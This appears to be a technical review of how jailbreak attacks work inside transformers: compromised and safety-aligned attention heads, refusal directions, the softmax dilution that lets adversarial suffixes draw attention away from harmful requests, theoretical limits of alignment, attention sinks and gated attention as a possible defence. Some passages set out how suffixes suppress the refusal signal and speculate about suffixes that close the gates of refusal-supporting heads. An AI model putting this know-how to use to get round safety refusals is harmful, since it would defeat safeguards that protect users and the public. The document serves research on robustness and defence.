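|---|---|---|
| None | about 0% | about 0% |
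| 8 compromised heads | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| All compromised heads | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| Same number of random heads as in the row above | 4.0% | 10.2% |

The random control makes it unlikely that general damage to the model explains the result. The replies also remained coherent and on topic, although Yin and colleagues did not run a full set of ability tests. Suppressing a few particular heads is therefore enough to produce jailbreak-like behaviour, but the researchers do not claim that real attacks work only in this way.

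The researchers' intervention changed the heads' contributions but not their attention weights, so it doesn't show that redirected attention suppresses these heads during an attack. To investigate this, they divided each head's activity among the input tokens, multiplying each token's attention weight by how much its value vector added to refusal compared with harmless inputs. The tokens of the harmful request affected both groups of heads similarly, but the attack's own text had opposite effects, with a median of about −1.5 standard deviations in the compromised heads and +1.5 in the safety-aligned heads.

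This suggests that the content of the added text matters as well as the attention it takes from the request. Displacing attention alone would not obviously raise activity in the safety-aligned heads. The negative score in the compromised heads is harder to interpret because it is relative to harmless inputs. A token with no content could also score below zero if harmless text normally adds something in that head.

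The surviving harm signal is also weaker than the original. In Llama-2, the average strength of activity across the middle-layer heads fell by 44 per cent, from 0.397 on plain harmful requests to 0.222 under attack. In Llama-3, it fell by 28 per cent, from 0.0086 to 0.0062. Suppressing the safety-aligned heads reduced the remaining signal by a further 18 per cent in Llama-2 and 14 per cent in Llama-3. These heads help preserve the signal, but most of it evidently has other sources.

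*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that safety withstood the removal of safety-related heads but was vulnerable when an attack redirected those heads' attention. This may not contradict Yin and colleagues' finding that suppressing eight heads is enough for a jailbreak, because their intervention subtracts a refusal signal, which can make a head work against refusal rather than only remove its contribution.

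Suppose ten heads each add 1 unit to the refusal signal, and the model refuses whenever the total is at least 5. Removing three heads leaves 7 units, so the model still refuses. If those three heads each contribute −1 instead, the total is 4 and the model complies. An attack can therefore succeed by changing what some heads contribute, even if the model would still refuse with those heads removed. But the two studies used different methods to identify heads, so they may not have studied the same kind.

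### Whether refusal has a single location

In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) infer from attacks on Llama-2 7B that refusal is spread across layers and positions. If refusal instead depended on one layer and one position, an attack would only need to disturb attention there.

Experiments on another Meta model seem to point the other way. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for which of Llama-3.2 3B's 28 layers controls refusal, using the same two tests as Arditi and colleagues. At the selected layer, removing a refusal direction eliminated all refusals of harmful requests, and adding it produced refusals on 93.8 per cent of harmless prompts.

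These findings are compatible because the residual stream carries a change at one layer forward to later layers. A single intervention can therefore control refusal even if many layers help build the signal. An attacker who can only change the text does not have the same control over a chosen layer and may have to weaken the signal in several places.

The Llama-3.2 experiments also show that a readable harm signal is not necessarily what causes a refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts were easiest to tell apart in layers 6 to 10, where the averages differed by about 2.4 to 2.5 standard deviations. But at layer 7, which had one of the largest gaps, no intervention strength passed both the removal test and the addition test, so the researchers could not use the signal there to control refusal in both directions. This may help explain how Yin and colleagues could find active safety-aligned heads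 in a model that was answering a harmful request.

Different layers may also control different aspects of a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) divided the refusal direction in Gemma-2 9B into components and disabled them at layers 9, 20 and 31. The components' effects were most distinct at layer 20. Disabling one component at layer 31 also changed refusals from first-person statements, such as "I cannot provide instructions", to warnings that the request was dangerous. A judge that looks only for phrases such as "I cannot" could count such a warning as a successful jailbreak, even if the reply contained nothing harmful.

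## What does the mathematics of attention guarantee?

A proof can cover every transformer, not just the few chat models tested in experiments. The softmax formula guarantees that any added text takes some attention away from the rest of the input. Other results concern how sharply attention can react to small changes. A prominent impossibility result about jailbreaks doesn't involve attention. None of these results proves that attention forces a model to give harmful replies.

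### How added tokens dilute the old ones

Softmax gives token j the weight e^(s_j)/Z, where s_j is the token's score and Z is the sum of the exponentiated scores of all the tokens that the position can attend to. Suppose an attacker adds tokens whose exponentiated scores sum to Z′, and the old scores stay the same. The numerator for token j doesn't change, but the total is now Z + Z′, so

new weight = e^(s_j)/(Z + Z′) = old weight × Z/(Z + Z′)

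In the earlier five-token example, Z is 12.1 and Z′ is 54.6, which gives the 18 per cent that each old token keeps. The added tokens cannot change the ratio between two old weights. They can only shrink all the old weights together and mix in their own content:

new output = Z/(Z + Z′) × old output + Z′/(Z + Z′) × weighted average of the added value vectors

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes the same two effects in prefix tuning, which adapts a model by training extra vectors placed before the input.

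The assumption that old scores stay the same is safe only in the first layer, and even there the added text may shift the position numbers of later tokens. By the second layer, those later tokens have taken in some of the added text's content, so their queries can change, and so can the scores of the old tokens. The formula still describes how the added tokens change the weights within each layer, given that layer's scores.

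When 1,000 tokens each have a score of 0, their exponentiated scores sum to 1,000. A new token then needs a score of about 6.9 to take half the attention (e^6.9 is about 1,000) and 9.1 to take 90 per cent. Longer inputs give little protection, because each tenfold increase in length raises the required score by only 2.3. An attacker can also lower the required score by adding more tokens. Together, 100 tokens take half the attention with a score of 2.3 each, and 1,000 do so with a score of 0.

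This dilution is architectural because softmax produces it whatever the weights, but training determines how large a lead one token can gain. If queries and keys have 64 entries with a typical size of 1, each vector has a length of 8, and the score is (8 × 8 × cos θ)/8 = 8 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. A score of 6.9 then requires a cosine of 0.86, so the vectors must be closely aligned. If training doubles the length of both vectors, a cosine of 0.22 is enough.

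### What a cap on scores would do

Developers can limit how far one token's score can exceed another's by rescaling every query and key to length 1 before multiplying them, a step called query-key normalisation. The score is then the cosine of the angle between them multiplied by a scale g. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, every score lies between −g and g. If g is learned during training, it can grow and loosen this limit.

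This step is usually meant to stabilize training, not to defend against attackers. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) describes it as a patch for attention scores that grow out of control during training. The paper also mentions another remedy, MuonClip, which constrains the query and key weights directly. Moonshot AI used MuonClip for a trillion-parameter model.

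The cap weakens as the attacker adds more tokens. The table gives the largest share of attention that added tokens can take when they all score at the top of the range and 1,000 other tokens score at the bottom.

| Range of scores | One added token | 20 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.7% | 12.9% |
| −2 to 2 | 5.2% | 52.2% |
| −3 to 3 | 28.7% | 89.0% |
| −5 to 5 | 95.7% | 99.8% |

With scores capped between −2 and 2, a single token can receive only about 5 per cent of the attention, but 20 tokens together can receive more than half. Adversarial suffixes often contain at least that many tokens, so the cap must be very tight to limit the attention to a suffix of ordinary length.

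A tight cap also prevents the model from concentrating on a token that matters. With scores limited to the same range of −2 to 2, a head could give the one relevant name among 1,000 other tokens no more than about 5 per cent of its attention. Nor could the head concentrate its attention on a sink, which, on the no-operation account that Su and colleagues discuss, is how a head avoids adding anything.

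The cap on scores must be about 4.6 for a head to put 90 per cent of its attention on one token among 1,000 others. An attacker's token can then tie with the relevant one but not outscore it, and each gets 47 per cent. Ten such tokens leave the relevant one with 9 per cent. So a cap loose enough for ordinary work still helps somewhat, because the attacker has to use many tokens instead of one with a very high score.

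### How far a small change can move the output

Mathematicians measure a function's sensitivity with a Lipschitz bound. A function f has a bound of K if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all x and y

The function 3x has a bound of 3, but the exponential function has no bound because it gets steeper without limit. A bound would be valuable for security because it would cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. If a model's output must move by 1 to change its decision, and the bound K is 10, no input change smaller than 0.1 can change that decision.

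*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that dot-product attention has no such bound over all possible inputs. Suppose three tokens are the single numbers 0, M and −M, and each serves as its own query, key and value. The first token's scores are all 0, so it attends equally to all three, and its output is their average, 0. If the first token rises to 0.01 and M is 10, its scores become roughly 0, 0.1 and −0.1, and its output moves to 0.67. If M is 100, the scores become roughly 0, 1 and −1, and the output moves to 57.5. The effect of the same input change grows without limit as M grows.

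*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov et al., 2025) shows that softmax changes the attention weights by at most half as much as the scores change, so softmax alone does not explain attention's sensitivity to small input changes. Sensitivity also depends on the size of the inputs, which determine both the scores and the values. Large inputs magnify a small change when the scores are computed, and the resulting change in the weights is then multiplied by large values.

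Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention that has a bound for any given input length. It scores two tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key, and uses the same matrix to produce both. In a small test on predicting text character by character, with a fixed learning rate, its best loss was 1.008 with 12 layers, against 1.017 for ordinary attention with 8 layers (lower is better). The missing bound therefore comes from dot-product scoring, which a working model can do without, at least at that scale. But this design still uses softmax, so added tokens dilute the old ones exactly as they do in ordinary attention.

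Unlimited inputs are also unrealistic. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) points out that transformers rescale each token's vector before attention, which keeps the inputs within a radius set by the trained weights. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues more simply that a model's input space is finite and therefore bounded. Attention has a Lipschitz bound when its inputs are limited in this way but, as Kim and colleagues warned, that bound can be too large to be useful.

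Castin and colleagues proved that, for n tokens within a fixed radius, the bound on how much attention can amplify a change in its input grows no faster than √n. Attention can reach that rate when a constant share of positions attend mainly to one token, which resembles what some attacks do. If 100 positions all copy one token, moving that token by 1 moves 100 outputs by 1 each, a total distance of √100 = 10.

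They then measured the sensitivity of attention layers on texts of n tokens, for n up to 100. In BERT and a randomly initialised GPT-2, sensitivity grew roughly as the fourth root of n. For vectors constructed to be a bad case, it grew as √n, but these vectors need not correspond to any real text. In trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer texts also produced larger vectors. The √n rate describes movement summed over all positions, whereas the first word of a reply depends on the final vector at one position. In the copying example, the vector at that position moves by only 1.

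A captured head can be unusually stable, so low sensitivity doesn't show that a head is attending to the right token. Yudin and colleagues proved that the sensitivity of softmax at a given input is at most a(1 − a + b), where a and b are the two largest attention weights. If two tokens have weights of 0.5 each, this limit is 0.5. If the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, the limit is about 0.02, so small changes in the attention scores hardly shift the weights.

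Training an image classifier with a penalty on this sensitivity raised its accuracy under one standard attack from 13.1 to 18.9 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 91.1 to 88.8 per cent. Under a stronger attack, accuracy rose only from 2.1 to 3.6 per cent, so the classifier was still far from robust.

### Enforcing a bound on a whole transformer

Bounds get worse with depth because the worst cases of successive layers multiply. If each layer adds to the running vector an output that can change as much as its input, the bound doubles at every layer and reaches 4,096 after 12. Newhouse and colleagues countered this by averaging each layer's output with the running vector instead of adding it. They also limited the size of the weight matrices throughout training and divided attention scores by d instead of √d, which keeps the scores between −1 and 1 when query and key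 entries have a typical size of 1.

A transformer with 145 million parameters and a sensitivity bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2 per cent of the time, against 39.4 per cent for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline required letting the bound rise to 10^264, which is too large to give any practical guarantee. That bound probably also overstates the model's real sensitivity by a huge margin, since it assumes the worst case at every layer. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the model with the 10^264 bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

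Small models did better. A transformer trained on Shakespeare with a bound below 2 reached a lower loss than the baseline (1.29 against 1.47), although the researchers caution that the baseline may have been poorly tuned. They haven't shown that the tradeoff must stay this severe for large models, and they suggest that a different architecture might reduce it. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, still reports only local bounds for standard attention, which usually has no global bound.

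Even a good Lipschitz bound would be poorly suited to suffix attacks, because it compares inputs of the same length and a suffix makes the input longer. Treating the suffix as a replacement for neutral filler avoids this problem, but replacing a token can be a large change. In Newhouse and colleagues' models, the vectors for two tokens can differ by as much as 2 in the units of the bound, so a bound of 10 would still let the output move by 20. These guarantees suit images better than text, because an attacker on images makes tiny changes to many pixels.

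### Limits that do not involve attention

A different line of theory starts from the probabilities that a model gives to text and ignores how the model computes them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ mostly produces bad behaviour, P₊ mostly produces good behaviour, and α is the share of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt changes these shares in the way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If β is the average amount by which each sentence of the prompt raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of P₋, then after n sentences

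odds of P₋ ≈ α/(1 − α) × e^(βn)

With α at one in a million and β at 1, the odds become even after about 14 sentences. If safety training reduces α to one in a trillion, the number rises only to 28. Training that makes bad behaviour rare without eliminating it leaves the model vulnerable to a long enough prompt. Wolf and colleagues also prove that picking the best of several replies gives no guarantee. If there is also a limit on how much a single sentence can shift the odds, a protective system prompt only delays the failure, and a user can cause it over several turns of conversation.

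This argument applies equally to a state-space model or any other system that assigns probabilities to text, because no step in it involves attention. It therefore supports the claim of a general weakness.

The argument needs more than a non-zero probability of bad behaviour, though its usual short summary mentions only that. Suppose a model gives harmful sentences a total probability of one in a billion after every possible text, including text already full of harmful sentences. The probability is never zero, yet no prompt can raise it. The theorem doesn't cover this model because it contains no source that keeps producing harmful text once it has started. Wolf and colleagues require such a source, and require every further sentence to help distinguish it from the good one. If β were 0.001 instead of 1, the prompt in the example would need almost 14,000 sentences, which may not fit in the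 model's context.

Experiments are needed to tell whether real models meet these conditions. In tests on Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues found that suitable prompts brought a model's output closer to that of a badly behaved version. They also saw preliminary signs that safety training makes bad behaviour easier to distinguish, which would raise β and partly offset the benefit of a smaller α. But their measure of behaviour is an average score for single sentences, and a model can score badly by being rude, which is much easier than giving correct instructions for something dangerous.

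Other theorems show that prompts have limits too. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, under stated assumptions, there are input-output pairs that a fixed one-layer transformer cannot be made to produce by adding a prompt of any length. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) shows that a model trained to predict flips of coins of every possible bias cannot be perfectly adapted, through its prompt, to a task with only two kinds of coin. More flips move the model towards a single estimate of the bias, and no sequence of heads and tails can restrict its predictions to exactly two possible biases. Even prompts made of trained vectors that match no real token did not overcome this limit.

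These results rule out the broad idea that the right prompt can make a model produce anything. They do not refute Wolf and colleagues' narrower claim that a prompt can bring out behaviour the model already contains. A jailbreak falls between the two cases, since the attacker doesn't need one exact output but relies on knowledge and abilities the model already has.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) addresses a separate trade-off, the best reward that alignment can achieve for a given departure from the original model. That limit doesn't depend on attention either, but it doesn't establish how well the resulting model would resist an attacker.

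### From moved attention to a harmful reply

No theorem about attention weights is enough to prove that a jailbreak exists, because the weights are only one part of the computation. If added tokens take a share w of a head's attention, the head's output changes by

w × (average value of the added tokens − old output)

If the two terms in brackets are equal, the output stays the same even when w is 0.9, but if they are far apart, even a small w can change it noticeably. In *ProTransformer*, Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024) stress that unusual values can pull the output in this way, and they propose robust averaging, which gives those values less influence.

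Prefix tuning is a practical example of the gap between changing a model's attention and getting the desired output. Its users can choose any vectors, while someone attacking through text must use tokens from the vocabulary. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* nevertheless reports that trained prefixes can change a language model's attention substantially and still perform badly.

Other heads and later layers can restore or cancel what an attention head contributes. Learned weights could also make dilution harmless. Suppose early layers mark a harmful request with an internal flag, and a later head always scores that flag 20 points above anything else. Since e^20 is about 485 million, 100,000 other tokens would together receive only 0.02 per cent of that head's attention. A suffix could not erase the flag either, because the suffix comes after the request.

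To defeat this head, an attacker would need text whose key matches the query as well as the flag's does but whose value is different. Keys and values come from the same vector through separate matrices, so whether such text exists depends on what the model has learned. If the text copied the flag's value too, it would only strengthen the refusal. The example also assumes that the model recognises the request as harmful, and that training can find these weights without making the model useless. Softmax permits such a head, but capping the attention scores between −2 and 2 would not. The flag could then lead by at most 4 points, and with that lead over 100,000 other tokens it would receive only about 0.05 per cent of the attention.

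## Does the transformer architecture force attention sinks?

Standard softmax attention makes sinks hard to avoid, but transformers can work without them. Many heads sometimes have to output nothing, and softmax gives them no direct way to do it, so they learn during training to direct their attention to a token where it does no harm. When designers give heads another way to output nothing, most of this attention moves off the sink, and the models predict text at least as well. It is unknown whether such models are also harder to jailbreak. No published study appears to have run the same attack on models that differ only in whether they have sinks.

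### The no-operation account

Many heads have a narrow function that applies at only a few positions in a text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the marker that opens every text. In the paper's example sentence, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the opening marker the shortest, so the head adds a lot to the residual stream when it attends to the apostrophe and almost nothing when it attends to the marker. This fits the no-operation account of sinks, in which a head with nothing relevant to retrieve attends to a token with almost no content.

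*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, whose theorem covers a task of this kind, shows why the head cannot spread its attention thinly instead. The head must output the average of the preceding tokens when it meets a trigger, and zero everywhere else. Suppose that at a position without a trigger it gives 10 per cent of its attention to an ordinary token. Its output can be close to zero only if that token's value vector is close to zero. (The proof rules out value vectors cancelling one another by considering shorter versions of the same text.) But the same token could also come before a trigger, and the head would then have to include it in the average, which it cannot do if the value matrix has erased the token's content. The head can therefore safely put its attention only on a token that never carries any content, which in this task is the opening marker.

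The proof uses two properties of softmax. The weights on the tokens always add up to at least some fixed positive amount, and adding a token never increases another token's weight. The same paper notes that the result also holds for any other attention formula with both properties. A formula that lets the weights on all real tokens shrink towards zero lacks the first property, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

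For models with several layers, the guarantee is much weaker. At least one layer must have a sink at some position without a trigger, but it could be any layer. In a trained softmax model with four layers of four heads each, one head put almost no attention on the first token while others had strong sinks. The theorem shows that softmax creates a strong need for sinks, but it doesn't prove that every language model must have them, because it covers only stacks of attention layers. A full transformer also has feed-forward parts that could, in principle, cancel unwanted output from a head.

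### How sinks form during training

Gu and colleagues trained language models under varied conditions to find out when attention sinks form. Sinks appeared once a model had trained effectively on enough data. They were less pronounced with small learning rates and more pronounced with weight decay, a technique that keeps a model's weights small. Changing the training data or the training objective could move the sink from the first token to another position.

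In LLaMA3-8B, the researchers found that the first token scores high because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries of other tokens. The key is also unusually short, which on its own would lower the score. They compare the sink to a bias, a constant that raises one token's score regardless of the text. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, models with up to 1 billion parameters formed no sinks. Ordinary training on ordinary text is therefore not enough to produce a sink if the weights don't have to sum to one.

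A model can develop this bias in more than one way. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* measured how much attention the first position received from tokens in the second half of a text, then disabled parts of the circuit.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Remove the learned query bias | 25% |
| Skip all feed-forward parts | 28% |
| Give the first position the position code of the second | 2% |
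| Erase the content of the first token | 56% |

The sink in GPT-2 thus depends on the first token's position embedding, not on which token it is. But architectures that lack one of the circuit's components still form sinks, so removing a component before training may only lead the model to form a sink using other components. This is why the more successful designs remove the need for a sink rather than the components that produce it.

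Another explanation is the causal mask, which prevents each token from attending to later ones. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the mask makes the first token unique. Every later token can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself, so its internal vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. This makes it a convenient sink. But the mask can't be the whole explanation, because BERT forms sinks on separators and vision transformers form them on background patches, though neither has a causal mask. The mask helps explain why language models usually put the sink on the first token, while the sum-to-one rule better explains why they need a sink.

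### What sinks do for the model

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also limit over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the vectors can become so similar that the model can no longer separate one token's information from another's. The researchers measure this mixing by how much a small change to one token can alter another token's final vector. To calculate an upper limit on this effect, they consider every route the change could take through the layers and multiply the attention weights along each one.

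Suppose a change reaches its destination in two steps, each with an attention weight of 0.2, so the product of the weights is 0.04. If a sink takes 90 per cent of the attention and the other weights shrink in proportion, each weight falls to 0.02 and the product falls to 0.0004. Reducing the weights tenfold in each layer therefore reduces this two-step effect a hundredfold.

The researchers tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking the effect on the other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed the opening marker, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because removing the marker may also disrupt the model in other ways. Their account also predicted that larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks, and they confirmed this in Meta's Llama 3.1 models and in their own training runs.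 In the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt went to the opening marker.

This finding complicates the case for treating sinks as a security flaw. An ordinary sink makes a model less sensitive to changes in its prompt, and an adversarial suffix is one such change. Removing the sink could make the model easier to disturb unless something else reduces that sensitivity.

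### Gated attention

One replacement for the sink is a gate, a learned control that scales down a head's output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants and found that the best place for the gate was directly after the attention step:

gated output = attention output × sigmoid(XW)

X is the internal vector at the position that is gathering information, and W is a learned matrix. The sigmoid keeps the gate between 0 and 1. If the gate is 0.02, the head contributes 2 per cent of what it otherwise would, whichever tokens it attends to. The attention weights still sum to one, but the head can now keep its output small without attending to an empty token.

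The gate reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and in one layer from 83 to 4 per cent. The models also improved slightly. The table gives their perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better), and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and training data | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, gated | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, gated |
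|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 6.026 | 5.761 | 58.8 | 60.8 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 7.499 | 7.404 | 50.2 | 51.2 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens | 6.180 | 6.130 | 59.1 | 59.6 |

In the 15-billion-parameter model, the gate added 201 million parameters, but adding as many parameters in extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A much smaller gate, with one number per head and 1.6 million parameters, lowered it to 5.792. Within each of the two smaller pairs, the models had the same number of parameters, so the improvement there can't be due to size. Gating slowed the models by less than 2 per cent and raised scores on a test of very long texts by more than 10 points.

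Qiu and colleagues attribute these gains partly to the gate making the computation more expressive, which it would do whether or not the model had sinks. The gains therefore don't show that removing sinks improves a model. To answer whether transformers need sinks, it is enough that the gated models did not get worse.

Production models also use the design, according to the survey by Su and colleagues that Wang (2026) cites in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*. Wang also cites Sun and colleagues (2026), who trained a model with 7 billion parameters and found that a gate computed from the current token eliminated its sinks. They concluded that a sink is an implicit gate, which a model stops using once it has an explicit one.

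### Modified softmax and learned sink biases

A designer can also change softmax to let the weights on real tokens sum to less than one. The simplest version adds 1 to the denominator, which has the same effect as adding an imaginary token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros. If four tokens each have a score of −3, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.25. With the extra 1, each gets about 0.04, and the imaginary token gets about 0.83.

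A learned sink bias makes the size of this extra term adjustable:

weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^b + Z)

Z is again the sum of the exponentiated scores of the real tokens. Each head learns its own value of b, which determines how readily it outputs nothing. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use this design. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), they include the learned score in the softmax, then discard its weight without scaling the others back up.

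Wang tested these designs in small models with 10 million to 350 million parameters. Within each size, Wang trained the models on the same data in the same order and varied only the attention mechanism. The learned bias reduced the prediction loss by 0.0185 at 10 million parameters and 0.0052 at 124 million, lowering perplexity by about 1.8 and 0.5 per cent. At 350 million, the reduction in loss was 0.0103, but with a standard error of 0.0084 it could easily be due to chance. Adding a gate on the value vectors reduced the loss further, and at the largest size the two mechanisms contributed about equally.

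The gate on the value vectors did not remove the sink when Wang used it alone. It depends only on the token being read, so it affects that token the same way for every position that attends to it. To replace a sink, a mechanism has to let a head use a token's content at one position and ignore it at another. Mechanisms controlled by the query can do this, and Wang found that they did remove the sink.

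Sigmoid attention without normalisation goes further by removing the requirement that attention weights sum to one. Gu and colleagues found that it prevents sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters, which is far smaller than current chat models. Gating and learned biases have been used in much larger models, and both leave the rest of the transformer intact. Sinks therefore fit the default-training reading of a structural weakness if "the architecture" means the transformer in general, but they are close to architectural if it means standard softmax attention with no other way to output nothing.

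### Sinks that carry information

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. A no-operation sink has a very short value vector, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, and many positions attend to it at once, so they all receive roughly the same content.

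The attention patterns can look identical, but the value vectors tell the two apart. Fesser and colleagues proved that if a sink receives at least a share 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output has a length of at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then

length of the sink's value vector ≤ (δ + εV)/(1 − ε)

For example, consider a sink that receives 95 per cent of the attention, in a head where the longest value vector has a length of 1. If the output has a length of at most 0.02, the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.07. A token with that much attention and a long value vector therefore cannot be performing a no-operation.

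The researchers then altered sinks in trained vision transformers. Setting the value vector of a no-operation sink to zero changed little, as expected, because the vector was already almost zero. Blocking attention to the sink was much more disruptive, since the attention then had to go to tokens with real content. For broadcast sinks, setting the value vectors to zero substantially changed the model's internal vectors, but replacing them with the sink's value vectors from another image had a much smaller effect. These sinks therefore broadcast largely the same information for every image.

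In a vision transformer trained for 50 epochs, gating reduced no-operation sinks from 0.25 per image to none but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. When the researchers also added a separate pathway for sharing information across the image, and a penalty that pushed shared content into it, broadcast sinks fell to 0.53. Adding registers, which are extra tokens meant to absorb surplus attention, only moved both kinds of sink onto those tokens. A model that loses its no-operation sinks may therefore keep, or even gain, sinks that spread content.

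Language models also form sinks other than the main one on the first token. Wong, Zhang and colleagues examined 11 model families in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* and found weaker sinks that form in the middle layers. Particular feed-forward modules there turn a token's vector towards the main sink's direction. The longer the resulting vector, the more attention the token draws and the more layers it remains a sink for. These secondary sinks appear as the main sink weakens.

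In image generators, attention can be a poor predictor of importance. Wu and Summa (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3, which starts from noise and refines a whole image in repeated steps, in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*. In a middle layer, the most-attended position received 9.5 per cent of the attention, roughly 400 times the average across more than 4,200 positions. These sinks moved between steps and were almost never at the first position.

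The researchers blocked attention to the top sink in each head while the model generated images for 553 prompts. This did not measurably change how well the images matched their prompts. Blocking the top five sinks slightly lowered a score trained on human preferences, by 0.002. But blocking sinks changed the images about six times as much as blocking the same number of random positions did. The sinks influenced which image the model produced, but the model could produce an equally suitable one without them.

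*Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for language models that fill in masked words over repeated steps. Masking their top sinks degrades these models only slightly, whereas removing sinks can severely damage models that write from left to right. How much a model relies on its sinks therefore depends on how it generates output as well as on softmax.

### Are the sinks in attacks the same thing?

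*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that suffix sinks push the model's internal vectors away from refusal. A nearly empty token could not do this by adding content. Suffix sinks also arise from optimised text near the end of the prompt, whereas an ordinary sink in a language model usually sits at the start of the text, whatever the text says.

Broadcast sinks are a closer match. They carry content that many positions read, and in vision transformers that content hardly depends on the image. A suffix that works on many different requests might work similarly, by adding much the same push against refusal each time. This is only an analogy between images and text, but researchers could test it by setting the value vectors of the suffix tokens to zero and leaving their attention weights unchanged. If the jailbreak still worked, the suffix would be acting mainly by taking attention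 away from other tokens. If the model refused again, the jailbreak would need the suffix's content.

The two kinds of sink could still arise partly through the same mechanism. A token in the middle of a text can become a secondary sink when its vector turns towards the direction of the main sink's vector, and an optimised suffix might trigger the same process. The match would have to be incomplete, however, because a suffix token that copied the main sink exactly would also copy its short value vector.

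Ordinary sinks may make an attack harder. When a sink holds 90 per cent of a head's attention, Z is ten times as large as it would be without the sink, so a suffix token needs a score 2.3 points higher to take half the attention. A learned sink bias can provide the same protection, because e^b also increases Z. A gated model without sinks would lack this protection, although a nearly closed gate would limit the damage from a captured head.

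None of the designs with a gate or a learned bias stops added text from diluting the rest of the input. A gate leaves the softmax weights unchanged and scales the output afterwards. With a learned bias, each old weight shrinks by the factor

(e^b + Z)/(e^b + Z + Z′)

where Z′ again comes from the added tokens. In the example with five tokens, the fifth left the others with 18 per cent of their former weight. Setting b to 0 raises this only to 19 per cent. A larger b makes the proportional loss smaller, but mostly because the imaginary token has already taken much of the attention.

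Sigmoid attention without normalisation prevents dilution, since each token's weight depends only on its own score. But the total weight has no fixed upper limit. Twenty suffix tokens with a score of 4 would each receive a weight of 0.98, for a total of almost 20, and could overwhelm the other tokens by adding so much content. Eliminating sinks doesn't necessarily eliminate dilution, and an attack could still succeed without either.

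A gate could also give attackers a new target. After the first layer, the vector that controls the gate at the formatting tokens contains information from the suffix. A suffix that closed the gates of heads that support refusal would weaken the refusal signal without attracting an unusual share of attention. It is an open question whether attackers could find such a suffix in practice.

Only an experiment can establish which of these effects is larger. Wang's models are the closest existing comparison, because models of the same size differ only in their attention mechanism. When Wang disturbed their value vectors during testing, the learned bias and the value gates gave different kinds of protection. But the disturbance was not an optimised attack, and the models had been trained only to predict web text, so they had no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat.

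Qiu and colleagues' paired models would be a better starting point. Their 1.7-billion-parameter models, one ordinary and one gated, have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. Researchers could give both the same safety training, confirm that they refuse equally often, and attack each separately. They would also need to measure whether the suffixes still become sinks in the gated model, since gating might remove only the sink on the first token.

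If attacks on the gated model needed far more computing power or failed much more often, that would be good evidence that the conditions producing ordinary sinks also help jailbreaks. If they succeeded equally often, with suffix tokens still drawing most of the attention, ordinary sinks would have little to do with the attacks' success. Comparing attacks on gpt-oss with attacks on another company's model can't replace this test, because the two models would also differ in size, data and safety training.

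## What do attention attacks on image models show?

Attacks on image models show that a small change to a picture can disrupt a transformer's attention badly enough to make the model fail. They don't show that attention is weaker than the alternatives, because the studies that attack attention most directly don't test similarly trained models that lack it. The best-matched comparison found convolutional networks about as vulnerable as transformers, but its attacks didn't target attention.

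### How one patch reaches the whole image

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 196 tokens. The computation then works much as in a language model, but without a causal mask, so every patch can attend to every other patch in every layer. Many of these models add a class token that collects information from the patches, and they classify the image from that token's final vector.

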